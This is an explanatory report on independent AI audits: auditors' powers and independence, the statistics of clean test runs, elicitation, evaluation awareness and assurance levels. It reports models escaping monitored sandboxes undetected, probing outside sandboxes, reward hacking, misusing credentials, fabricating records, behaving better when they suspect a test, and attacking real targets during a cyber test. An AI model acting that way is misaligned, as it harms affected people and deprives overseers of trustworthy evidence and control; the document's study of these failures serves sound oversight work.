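# What independent AI auditors can and cannot do when the decision belongs to someone else

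## What an independent AI audit is and who holds which powers

In an independent AI audit, a body outside the company that builds an AI system (the developer) examines a stated claim about the system or the developer's practices. The auditor compares the claim with a stated criterion, which may be a law, an industry standard or the developer's own safety policy, and reports how well the evidence supports the claim. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta run their own safety tests and normally decide for themselves whether to train a model further, use it inside the company or release it.

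Customers, insurers, investors and governments live with those decisions and mostly cannot check the reasoning behind them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for bringing in outsiders. A developer cannot foresee every risk its systems create, and commercial pressure to ship can lead its safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. They use "frontier AI auditing" more strictly than everyday usage would, to mean rigorous outside work on the most capable systems, based on deep access to non-public information. In January 2026 they wrote that such auditing did not yet exist. Yet they also count a recent review among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance (the confidence a reader can place in an audit), so the boundary of their definition is unclear.

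### Audits, evaluations, red-teaming and investigations

For *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) and her team sorted hundreds of assessment efforts from industry, academia and government. She found that people sometimes treat "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" as synonyms and sometimes use one of these terms for very different activities. She worries that if lawmakers require red teaming without settling what it is for, companies can comply with a checkbox exercise.

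An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures models' abilities in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Auditors use evaluations, along with documents, logs and interviews, to judge whether the evidence supports a claim like "this model is safe to release".

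Brundage and colleagues count a review of an Anthropic report as an early audit. Anthropic had written the report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) then judged how well Anthropic's claim stood up by examining the company's methods, evaluation results and descriptions of deployment and safeguards. Audits also cover systems that are far from the frontier. Bogen cites New York City's Local Law 144, under which independent auditors measure automated hiring tools for a specific kind of bias. She thinks this works well for comparing companies but poorly for finding forms of discrimination that nobody thought to measure.

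In red-teaming, testers attack the system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes adversarial testing as structured attempts to get around a model's safeguards with techniques that malicious users might try. Gray Swan, a specialist firm, does this kind of work. Other people use "red-teaming" to mean open-ended exploration for unexpected behavior. Either kind of testing can prove that a weakness exists, but it cannot rule out weaknesses that a better attacker might find.

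An incident investigation starts from an event, and there may be no prior claim to check. In August 2026, for example, METR published an outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigator first asks what happened and why, and only then whether anyone's safety assurances were false.

Auditors in older fields also sort assessments by who does them. In a first-party assessment, an organisation examines itself, as Anthropic does when it tests a new Claude model. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone else with a stake examines a supplier, as a bank would if it tried to make a model fail before buying access to it. A third-party assessor should have neither kind of stake. SecureBio's work on Astra is an example. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, which does not fit neatly into any of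 these categories.

Most of the third-party work that developers cite is only moderately independent on Bogen's scale, which grades independence as low, moderate or high. Her moderate group includes outside teams whose contracts limit what they may share and when, along with some companies' internal audit departments. Outsiders who test unreleased models almost always work under confidential contracts, so they fall into this group. Her high grade goes to people who may have no contract with the company at all, but they often lack the technical access to check much.

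### Four powers

Suppose a developer claims its new model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, and plans to release the model on that basis. An outsider might hold any of four powers over what happens next.

An auditor with the power to see evidence can examine the test questions, the full transcripts, the scoring rules and perhaps a version of the model without its trained refusals. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information auditors might need, from output probabilities to board minutes.

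The power to verify a claim is the power to check it against the evidence. An assessor might rerun the tests whose results fell closest to the danger threshold, or examine whether the test questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of textbook microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum recommends both.

The power to challenge a decision is the power to dispute the developer's evidence, reasoning or conclusion and ask for an answer. A developer can draw a bad inference from correct numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's list of common flaws includes treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence and assuming that adversaries will not think of simple tricks. A challenge achieves little if nobody has to respond to it. Bogen has seen assessors identify a problem that the people in charge found interesting but did not let change their plans.

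The last powers are to make the decision and to stop it. Different bodies can also hold these two, since a body that can block a release usually cannot order one.

An outsider can hold one power without the next. For example, someone who spends an afternoon reading a confidential safety report has seen evidence but has not verified any of it. Someone with access only to the public product can sometimes disprove a claim by getting the model to give help it is supposed to refuse, but can almost never prove one. The table shows who holds which powers in four occupations, with the first three described as they exist in the United States.

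| | See evidence | Verify a claim | Challenge a decision | Make or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor | Yes: books, records, staff. Can refuse an opinion if the client withholds them | Yes: gives an opinion on the accounts | Yes: can object to management's accounting and qualify the opinion | No: management decides |
| Resident bank examiner | Yes, by law | Yes | Yes: management has to answer written findings | Not personally: the examiner's agency can issue binding orders |
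| Accident investigator | Yes: wreckage, records, witnesses, with power of subpoena | Yes: determines the probable cause | Yes, through public recommendations | No: the aviation regulator can ground aircraft |
| AI evaluator in 2026 | What the developer grants | In part, within that access | Sometimes: the contract may limit publication, and the developer rarely owes an answer | No: the developer decides |

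Two of the other three occupations also have a "no" in the last column, so AI evaluators are not unusual in lacking stop authority. Their problems start in the first column, because an evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to share can verify only part of the claim and challenge only the reasoning the developer has disclosed. The other occupations also have outside backing. A listed company needs an acceptable audit opinion to file its accounts, so its managers have a strong reason to settle a dispute with the auditor. When accident investigators address a recommendation to the US Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days.

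### Why auditors stay out of management

The usual justification for giving auditors no say in what happens after they find a problem is that they would later have to audit their own decisions. This is known as the self-review problem.

American securities law has a developed version of this idea. Under its independence rule for accountants, the Securities and Exchange Commission (2021) considers whether a relationship would create shared or conflicting interests between accountants and their client, have accountants audit their own work, have them act as the client's managers or employees, or make them the client's advocates. The Commission will not recognise accountants as independent if they are incapable of impartial judgment, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would doubt that they are capable of it.

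The same problem can arise in AI. If an evaluator sits on the committee that approves a model's release in March, and in June audits whether the safeguards at release were adequate, the evaluator would have to report their own mistake to find that they were not. Some evaluators would do so, but a reader of the audit cannot tell whether this one would, and that alone makes a favourable report less valuable.

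Smaller jobs raise the same difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum describes "supplementation", in which outsiders design specialised tests for a developer or provide extra staff during busy periods. This work is useful, but a group that built a developer's biology test is badly placed to judge later whether the test measures the right thing. A veto creates a similar problem, because any release that the auditor could have blocked but did not is partly the auditor's decision.

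If auditors can examine but not give orders, they can be right and still be ignored. Bank supervision also complicates the case for a strict separation of the two powers, since a single agency holds both. The best reply is probably that a bank supervisor is a public authority with a legal mandate and does not run the bank. Even so, an agency that let a practice pass last year has some reason to go easy on it this year. This self-review problem is a reason to give stop authority to someone other than the auditor, but not to leave it with the developer alone. Relying on the developer carries its own risk. In aviation, Brundage and colleagues trace the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly to the manufacturer's excessive self-certification and to deference toward the company.

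An auditor may challenge the developer's decisions. For example, it can report that the evidence does not support the developer's threshold for dangerous capability, and it can recommend a stricter one. If it sets the threshold itself, it takes on management's role. Recommendations are a grey area because the auditor may return a year later to judge a fix it proposed.

### METR and the word "audit"

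The first outside testers of frontier models held almost none of the four powers, and one of them, METR, objected when people called its work an audit. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that OpenAI invited to test early versions of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The team did similar pilot work on Anthropic's Claude. In an early clarification, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and denied that it had provided meaningful oversight.

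It had several reasons. The work took place under confidentiality agreements, and METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform a decision about deployment. METR also had too little access for a proper evaluation. It pointed out that OpenAI had conceded in its system card, the report a developer issues with a new model, that the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version OpenAI released.

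A reassuring result on an early version might not have carried over to the released model, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to factors that had limited the earlier versions. It wrote that the testers would need to experiment on the final version, with their own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach a reliable judgment about its riskier emergent capabilities.

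As of 2026, the clarification no longer describes METR. Besides reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report, METR has since read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable, which the old terms would have ruled out.

### Who does the work in late 2026

The field is small. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that dedicated frontier-safety evaluators probably had a few hundred staff in total. Nonprofit evaluators include METR; Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive; and Transluce, whose head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing* and focuses on how audits should be run. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models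 for their governments. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Commercial firms range from the security specialist Irregular to the consultancy Accenture, whose staff are due to work inside Anthropic with employee-like access.

Demand for independent AI auditors is about to rise. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They endorsed four layers of control: internal controls on each company's models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's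 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The board committee is to receive the outsider's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems identified.

Of the four powers, the accord promises verification and offers a route for challenge, since the auditor can report to a committee above the managers who run the controls. The clause on auditors sets no minimum access and grants no right to publish, and the company keeps the power to order a stop. The accord has no legal force. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that it sets out only what companies "should" do, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*,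 found no announced means of enforcing it. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has since suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

In early December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House also changed the job description slightly, saying in a statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". This may be loose drafting, but taken literally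 it would have the auditor operate one of the controls that an outsider is meant to check under the accord.

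## Fixing the claim: what an audit can establish and how firmly

Under the White House accord, outside auditors are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". An auditor could take this as a procedural question about whether the company switched its monitoring on and whether anyone read the alerts. Logs and interviews can mostly settle that. The phrase could also mean that the monitoring will catch an AI agent that tries to leave its sandbox (the closed environment it has to work in) next March, which is a prediction that logs can't settle. The two readings need different evidence and support very different degrees of confidence, so the auditor and the company have to agree on the claim before testing begins.

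### What would settle it

A claim that a model can do something is the easiest to establish, because one success is enough. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing hacking ability, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first try. Provided the transcript shows a real break-in and no cheating, that run alone proved the model could do it. The model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, at a median cost of $168, so the ability is also reliable and cheap to use. AISI stressed that these results show only the minimum the model can do.

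A claim that an event occurred is also fairly easy to check if someone kept the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an earlier AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. An auditor with the transcripts can confirm that each of those nine cases occurred.

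Showing that nothing else happened is harder. After four incidents in which a misconfiguration connected its models to the open internet during tests, Anthropic scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still do so about 6% of the time. All four also occurred in environments that a single evaluation partner built, so they are weak evidence of whether the search would catch other kinds of incidents.

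To check whether staff followed a procedure, an auditor compares the written policy with checklists, escalation logs and decision records, and interviews the people involved. For a single release, this can come close to proving that each step took place. It is weaker evidence that staff did the steps well, because a reviewer's signature on a safety report doesn't show whether they spent five minutes or five days on it.

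Claims about what a model cannot do are much less certain. In AISI's runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy on every attempt, which shows that it did not break in with the tools, instructions and computing budget it had. A claim that a model cannot do something covers every way of using it, including ways nobody has thought of, and a tester can try only some of them.

A claim that a model will not misbehave in use has the same problem and a second one, which is that it concerns how the model tends to behave in situations that mostly have not arisen. OpenAI concedes in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every possible environment and that the company relies on proxies.

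Small changes in the wording of such a claim can also change the answer. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, a test for which Anthropic wrote more than 1,700 scenarios in which an agent has a routine task, a deliberately weak sandbox and something useful just outside it. Recent Claude models looked or reached outside 21–32% of the time, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Anthropic could truthfully say that its agents nearly always respect a sandbox whose rules they know, and a critic could say just as truthfully that they often look outside. The auditor has to decide beforehand whether looking counts as a violation, and whether the company's real deployments include those instructions.

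### Zero failures in 300 trials

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 300 tasks representative of real use and sees no misbehavior. How high could the true failure rate still be?

If the model fails each task independently with probability p, it passes all 300 with probability (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 0.00994, or about 1%. At any higher failure rate, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

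A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 trials cannot show that. The auditor would need about three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure in a million uses.

Real tests usually don't meet the assumptions behind this calculation, often in ways that make the model look better than it is. If the 300 tasks are 30 variations on each of ten scenarios, the auditor may have closer to ten independent trials, for which the bound is 26%. If the scoring tool misses half of all failures, the 1% bound becomes 2%. When UK AISI measured how often models cheat in its evaluations, its staff refined their automated monitor several times and checked it against cheating that people had identified by hand. They still described the resulting rates as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases.

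Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the harm and on how often a model has the opportunity to cause it. Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which a model passes the check on a task without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives GPT-6.2 Astra's rate as 0.8% across 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model tested. Gray Swan warns that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, so even a small rate adds up. If a company's agents have 1,000 a day, a 0.8% rate means about eight dishonest actions a day. That might be tolerable in code that somebody reviews. For failures that could kill people, no practical number of random trials can show that the rate is low enough.

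Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them. OpenAI gives AI auditor agents a lot of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. The agents change the task or the environment, watch how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records for lost data. But trials chosen to provoke failure don't represent ordinary use, so the 3/n rule does not apply to them. If a search finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how good the search was.

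### How much a pass should reassure

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. The auditor's test finds the capability 70% of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm.

Among 1,000 models like this one, about 200 have the capability. The test detects it in 140 of them and misses it in 60. The 800 models without it all pass, so 60 of the 860 models that pass have the capability, a 7% chance for any one of them. If the test detects the capability only 30% of the time, 140 of the 940 models that pass have it, and the chance rises to 15%. If the test never detects it, every model passes and the chance stays at 20%.

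If a test never gives false alarms, a single detection raises the probability that the problem exists to 100%, whatever the auditor believed beforehand. A pass only lowers that probability, and lowers it less when the test is weak. Passing a second test would lower it further, unless the two tests share tools that make them miss the same cases.

The starting figure is a matter of judgment. With the 70% test, a developer who starts at 5% ends below 2% after a pass, while a critic who starts at 50% ends at 23%, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. An auditor cannot settle that disagreement but can at least estimate the detection rate and publish it, for example by running the same procedure on models proven to have a version of the capability. Even this estimate is rough, because finding the capability in seven of ten such models is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from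 about 35% to 93%.

### Elicitation

Weak elicitation, which means failing to bring out the most a model can do, lowers the detection rate, and the tester may not notice. AISI's simulation The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reproduces a chart of how many steps each model completed as it used more tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The chart runs to 100 million tokens. Older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply past a million. A tester who stopped every run at a million tokens would have measured GPT-4o about correctly but badly underestimated Mythos Preview.

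In the worked example, if a limit like this cut the detection rate from 70% to 30%, the auditor could still report a pass, but the chance that a problem remained after a pass would roughly double, from 7% to 15%.

Refusals can also hide a model's ability. In December 2026 AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study of how easily monitors can catch misbehaving agents. The researchers conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one experiment, they had models try to get out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. The figures here come from a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards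 off refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

Counting refusals as failures to escape would bring the 45% down to about 16%. The lower figure is better for estimating how often this version escapes undetected when told to try, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the model could do once an attacker got past its refusals.

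### Evaluation awareness

A test can also be less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the same study, AISI examined whether models took account of being watched or tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-launch test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网.

Tests of this kind often put the model in an invented job. To test earlier Claude models, UK AISI simulated safety research inside an AI company and looked for signs that the model would sabotage the research. A model that recognizes the simulation may behave as it thinks the tester wants. Measuring how often models voice suspicion is also complicated, because some automated testers can rewind the conversation when this happens and try a different line. The measured rate then depends on whether one counts every branch or only the last.

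The 96% figure measures suspicion in one model and one test. To work out how much suspicion distorts the results, an auditor would also need to know how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use and how that suspicion changes its behavior.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes such a comparison, which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen made for six models. They compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' outputs expressed awareness of being tested in 57–84% of test cases and 5–24% of real ones. All six models behaved worse in the test than in the real cases, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although one might expect awareness of a test to improve behaviour.

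Hsu and Arnesen argue that the result depends on what the model guesses the test is for. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the tester wanted it to resist malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Six models is a small sample, and the researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, their result means an auditor cannot just mark down every good score by a fixed amount. The ranking of the models was more reliable than the scores. According to OpenAI, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

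Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an environment that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. The rates for the previous version, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, anyone who tested Fable 5.2 in an obvious test setting could have understated its cheating by a factor of about five, while the same setting would have given a roughly accurate rate for Fable 5.1.

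peralice's method is simple enough for an auditor to copy, though peralice found the measurements expensive and tried only one change of wording. The auditor need not show that the model has no idea it is in a test, which will probably become impossible as models improve. It can check a different claim, that the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance and complains that the company's report on Mythos 5.2 lacks the figures needed to judge it. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company gave little indication of how the choices changed or by how much.

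A deliberately deceptive model is the worst case. Redwood Research argues that if models often know that someone is auditing them, and can hide bad intentions without monitors noticing, testers should not expect to catch even a thoroughly misaligned one. In the worked example, the detection rate for such a model would be close to zero, so the auditor would learn almost nothing from a pass. Redwood suggests measuring how well models evade detection and using the result to decide how far to trust a clean assessment.

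Bad behavior in a test is informative even when the model thought the situation was artificial. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the AISI incident by recreating the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model claims its targets are simulated. In effect, an auditor should discount a model's belief that it was being tested as an excuse for bad behavior, but worry that such a belief could explain good behavior.

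AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models noticed the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A customer deciding whether to give one of these models access to its systems would want to know which explanation is right, but could not tell from the pass rate alone.

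### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how far they can rely on it. Each level builds on the auditor's access at the level below. A "safety case" in the table is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

| Level | Evidence | Problems the auditor can detect | Problems the auditor can miss |
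|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system: remote access to several versions, with safety filters on and off; written statements from the company | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least: partial access to system internals, safety cases, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
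| AAL-3, high | Years: full access to all models, records of computing use, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; material misstatements | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous: several separate audit teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

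In January 2026 the group considered only AAL-1 achievable, but expected AAL-2 to follow by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They suggested early 2027 at best for AAL-3 and late 2027 at best for AAL-4, and called both dates uncertain. They want every frontier developer to meet at least AAL-1, and the leading few to aim for AAL-2 soon. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year.

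The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for the companies now hiring auditors. At AAL-1, the auditor largely trusts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. Both levels are better suited to finding mistakes than fraud.

Higher levels mainly improve protection against being misled by the company, and do less to protect against being misled by the model. AAL-2 auditors use some access to the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance. But even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the remaining uncertainties. An auditor who had read all of the company's emails could still not know how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring.

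The wording of a conclusion matters as much as its level. Brundage and colleagues give this example for AAL-1: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". They include the three-week duration and the type of access, which helps, but a hurried reader will still conclude that the system cannot assist with such attacks. A more useful version would state how many attempts the auditor made, how many tokens each attempt could use, whether refusals were off, and how often the same method finds the ability in models that have it.

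### When a finding expires

An audit conclusion holds for a particular model, with particular safeguards, in a particular use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state these conditions in each certificate, and to flag or downgrade the certificate when a condition changes materially. There is still no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

A new version of a model is the obvious reason to revisit an audit's findings, and it may have the same name as the old one. No model AISI tested, including the first version of Mythos Preview, had solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. A later version of Mythos Preview solved it in three of ten attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, notes that AISI reported this only a month after the model's initial launch. On The Last Ones, the success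 rate rose from three in ten to six in ten. With so few attempts, luck could explain either improvement. But the three successes show that the later version can solve Cooling Tower, so anyone still relying on the earlier failures would be wrong about what the model can do. Epoch AI found that some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5 were not necessarily wrong, because they were talking about the earlier version.

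An auditor may also test a version that is more capable than the one released. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. A finding about the early version might be too pessimistic about the released one. METR had the opposite worry about GPT-4 in 2023.

A change in safeguards can invalidate an audit finding even if the model does not change. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Mythos 5.2 and, with stricter safeguards, as Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocked requests in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. That may be true if the new filters block fewer harmless requests, but the count alone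 can't establish whether the requests no longer blocked were harmless or real attacks. An auditor who had approved the filters on Fable 5.1 would need to attack the new ones before extending the approval.

Developers start using a model internally before they release it, so an audit timed to the release can miss the period of greatest concern. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is more likely to come from internal use than from customers' use. An agent inside the developer may have access to research code, computing clusters and the systems for training the next model. By the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it already had a newer internal model, which thezvi describes as reasonably close in capability. A certificate for Mythos 5.2 would not cover the newer model. For claims about internal risk, the audit should start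 before staff begin using a model, and the certificate should lapse when they switch to another.

New information can undermine an audit's conclusion even if the system hasn't changed. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from the company's earlier "very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. Anyone relying on an audit that had endorsed "very low" would have needed to know about those incidents too.

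Tests also become outdated. OpenAI warns that new models may easily recognize a simulated environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation. Running the same test on each new model makes the results look comparable even as the test gets weaker. Arguments become outdated too. Anthropic presents its risk assessment for a new model as a list of changes from the last one. thezvi likes the format but fears that it lets a company dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer holds. An auditor can guard against this by periodically reassessing the whole argument without relying on the previous conclusion.

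### Auditing the model or the company

Auditors can assess each important release separately, or they can periodically assess the whole company, including everything it is running, its computing hardware, its security and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues favor the company-wide approach because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the developer's overall risk. The flagship product may be well controlled while an internal tool has broader permissions and weaker safeguards. Strong security around the public product does little good if a thief can copy the model from the training cluster and run it without safeguards.

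Another reason to examine the company is that a model may be replaced before an audit of it is finished. Anthropic dated the system card for Mythos 5.1 to 1 September 2026, and Mythos 5.2 was out by 10 November, ten weeks later. An AAL-2 audit takes months at least, so an auditor who began one when Mythos 5.1 came out would probably have finished after Mythos 5.2 was released. The company's procedures for approving releases, tracking computing use and responding to incidents change more slowly, so findings about them can still apply after a model is replaced.

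They are also less specific. A company with excellent procedures can still produce a dangerous model, and a twice-yearly audit could leave two releases unexamined between audits. Brundage and colleagues propose yearly or half-yearly reviews of governance and safety culture, extra reviews when a release, a major training run or an incident occurs, and continuous automated checks on how the deployed system behaves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise argues for shifting the emphasis from testing before release to staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. METR has piloted company-level assessments, though most outside testing is still tied to individual models.

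Model-by-model testing also depends on the developer handing over each model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although METR did test it. AISI resumed testing with Mythos 5.2. Someone comparing AISI's results across versions would find an unexplained gap at 5.1. An auditor with a company-wide mandate could have asked who decided not to give AISI the model and why.

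## Securing independence: who chooses, pays and can replace the auditor

Anthropic may have had a good reason to give Mythos 5.1 to METR and not to AISI, but a developer that chooses its testers for each model could also choose those it expects to be lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers, and experts see this as a concern for the reviewers' independence, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report on NDTV. The White House accord doesn't change this, since the companies hire their own auditors.

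Anthropic's own standard, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Although independence is partly a state of mind that outsiders can't inspect, they can inspect the arrangements that bias an auditor's judgment.

| Arrangement | Bias it can create | What a reader can look for |
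|---|---|---|
| Selection: the developer picks the auditor | Auditors with a name for leniency get more work | Who made the appointment; whether the developer approached other auditors first; a change of auditor soon after a critical report |
| Payment: the developer pays | The auditor avoids findings that could cost it the next contract | The fee and its share of the auditor's income; any payment that depends on the result; a fee too low to cover the work |
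| Other business with the developer | A bad finding hurts sales elsewhere in the auditor's firm | Joint ventures, resale deals, consulting contracts |
| Equity and future jobs | Staff gain if the developer prospers, or hope to work there | Declarations of shareholdings; a waiting period before staff can change sides |
| Continued access | The auditor softens criticism so that the developer will let it back in | Whether the developer can end access without giving a reason; unexplained gaps in a series of tests |
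| Control of method | The developer steers the auditor toward questions it expects to pass | Who chose the tests and thresholds; what the auditor wanted to test but couldn't |

These biases can affect the outcome even when every auditor reports honestly. Suppose a model is unsafe, and five competent auditors would each mistakenly approve it 10% of the time, independently of one another. If a lottery picks the auditor, the chance of a wrong approval is 10%. If the developer can sound out all five and hire one who leans toward approval, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If the auditors all rely on the same flawed test, shopping around gains the developer little, but a lottery doesn't protect the public from that flaw either.

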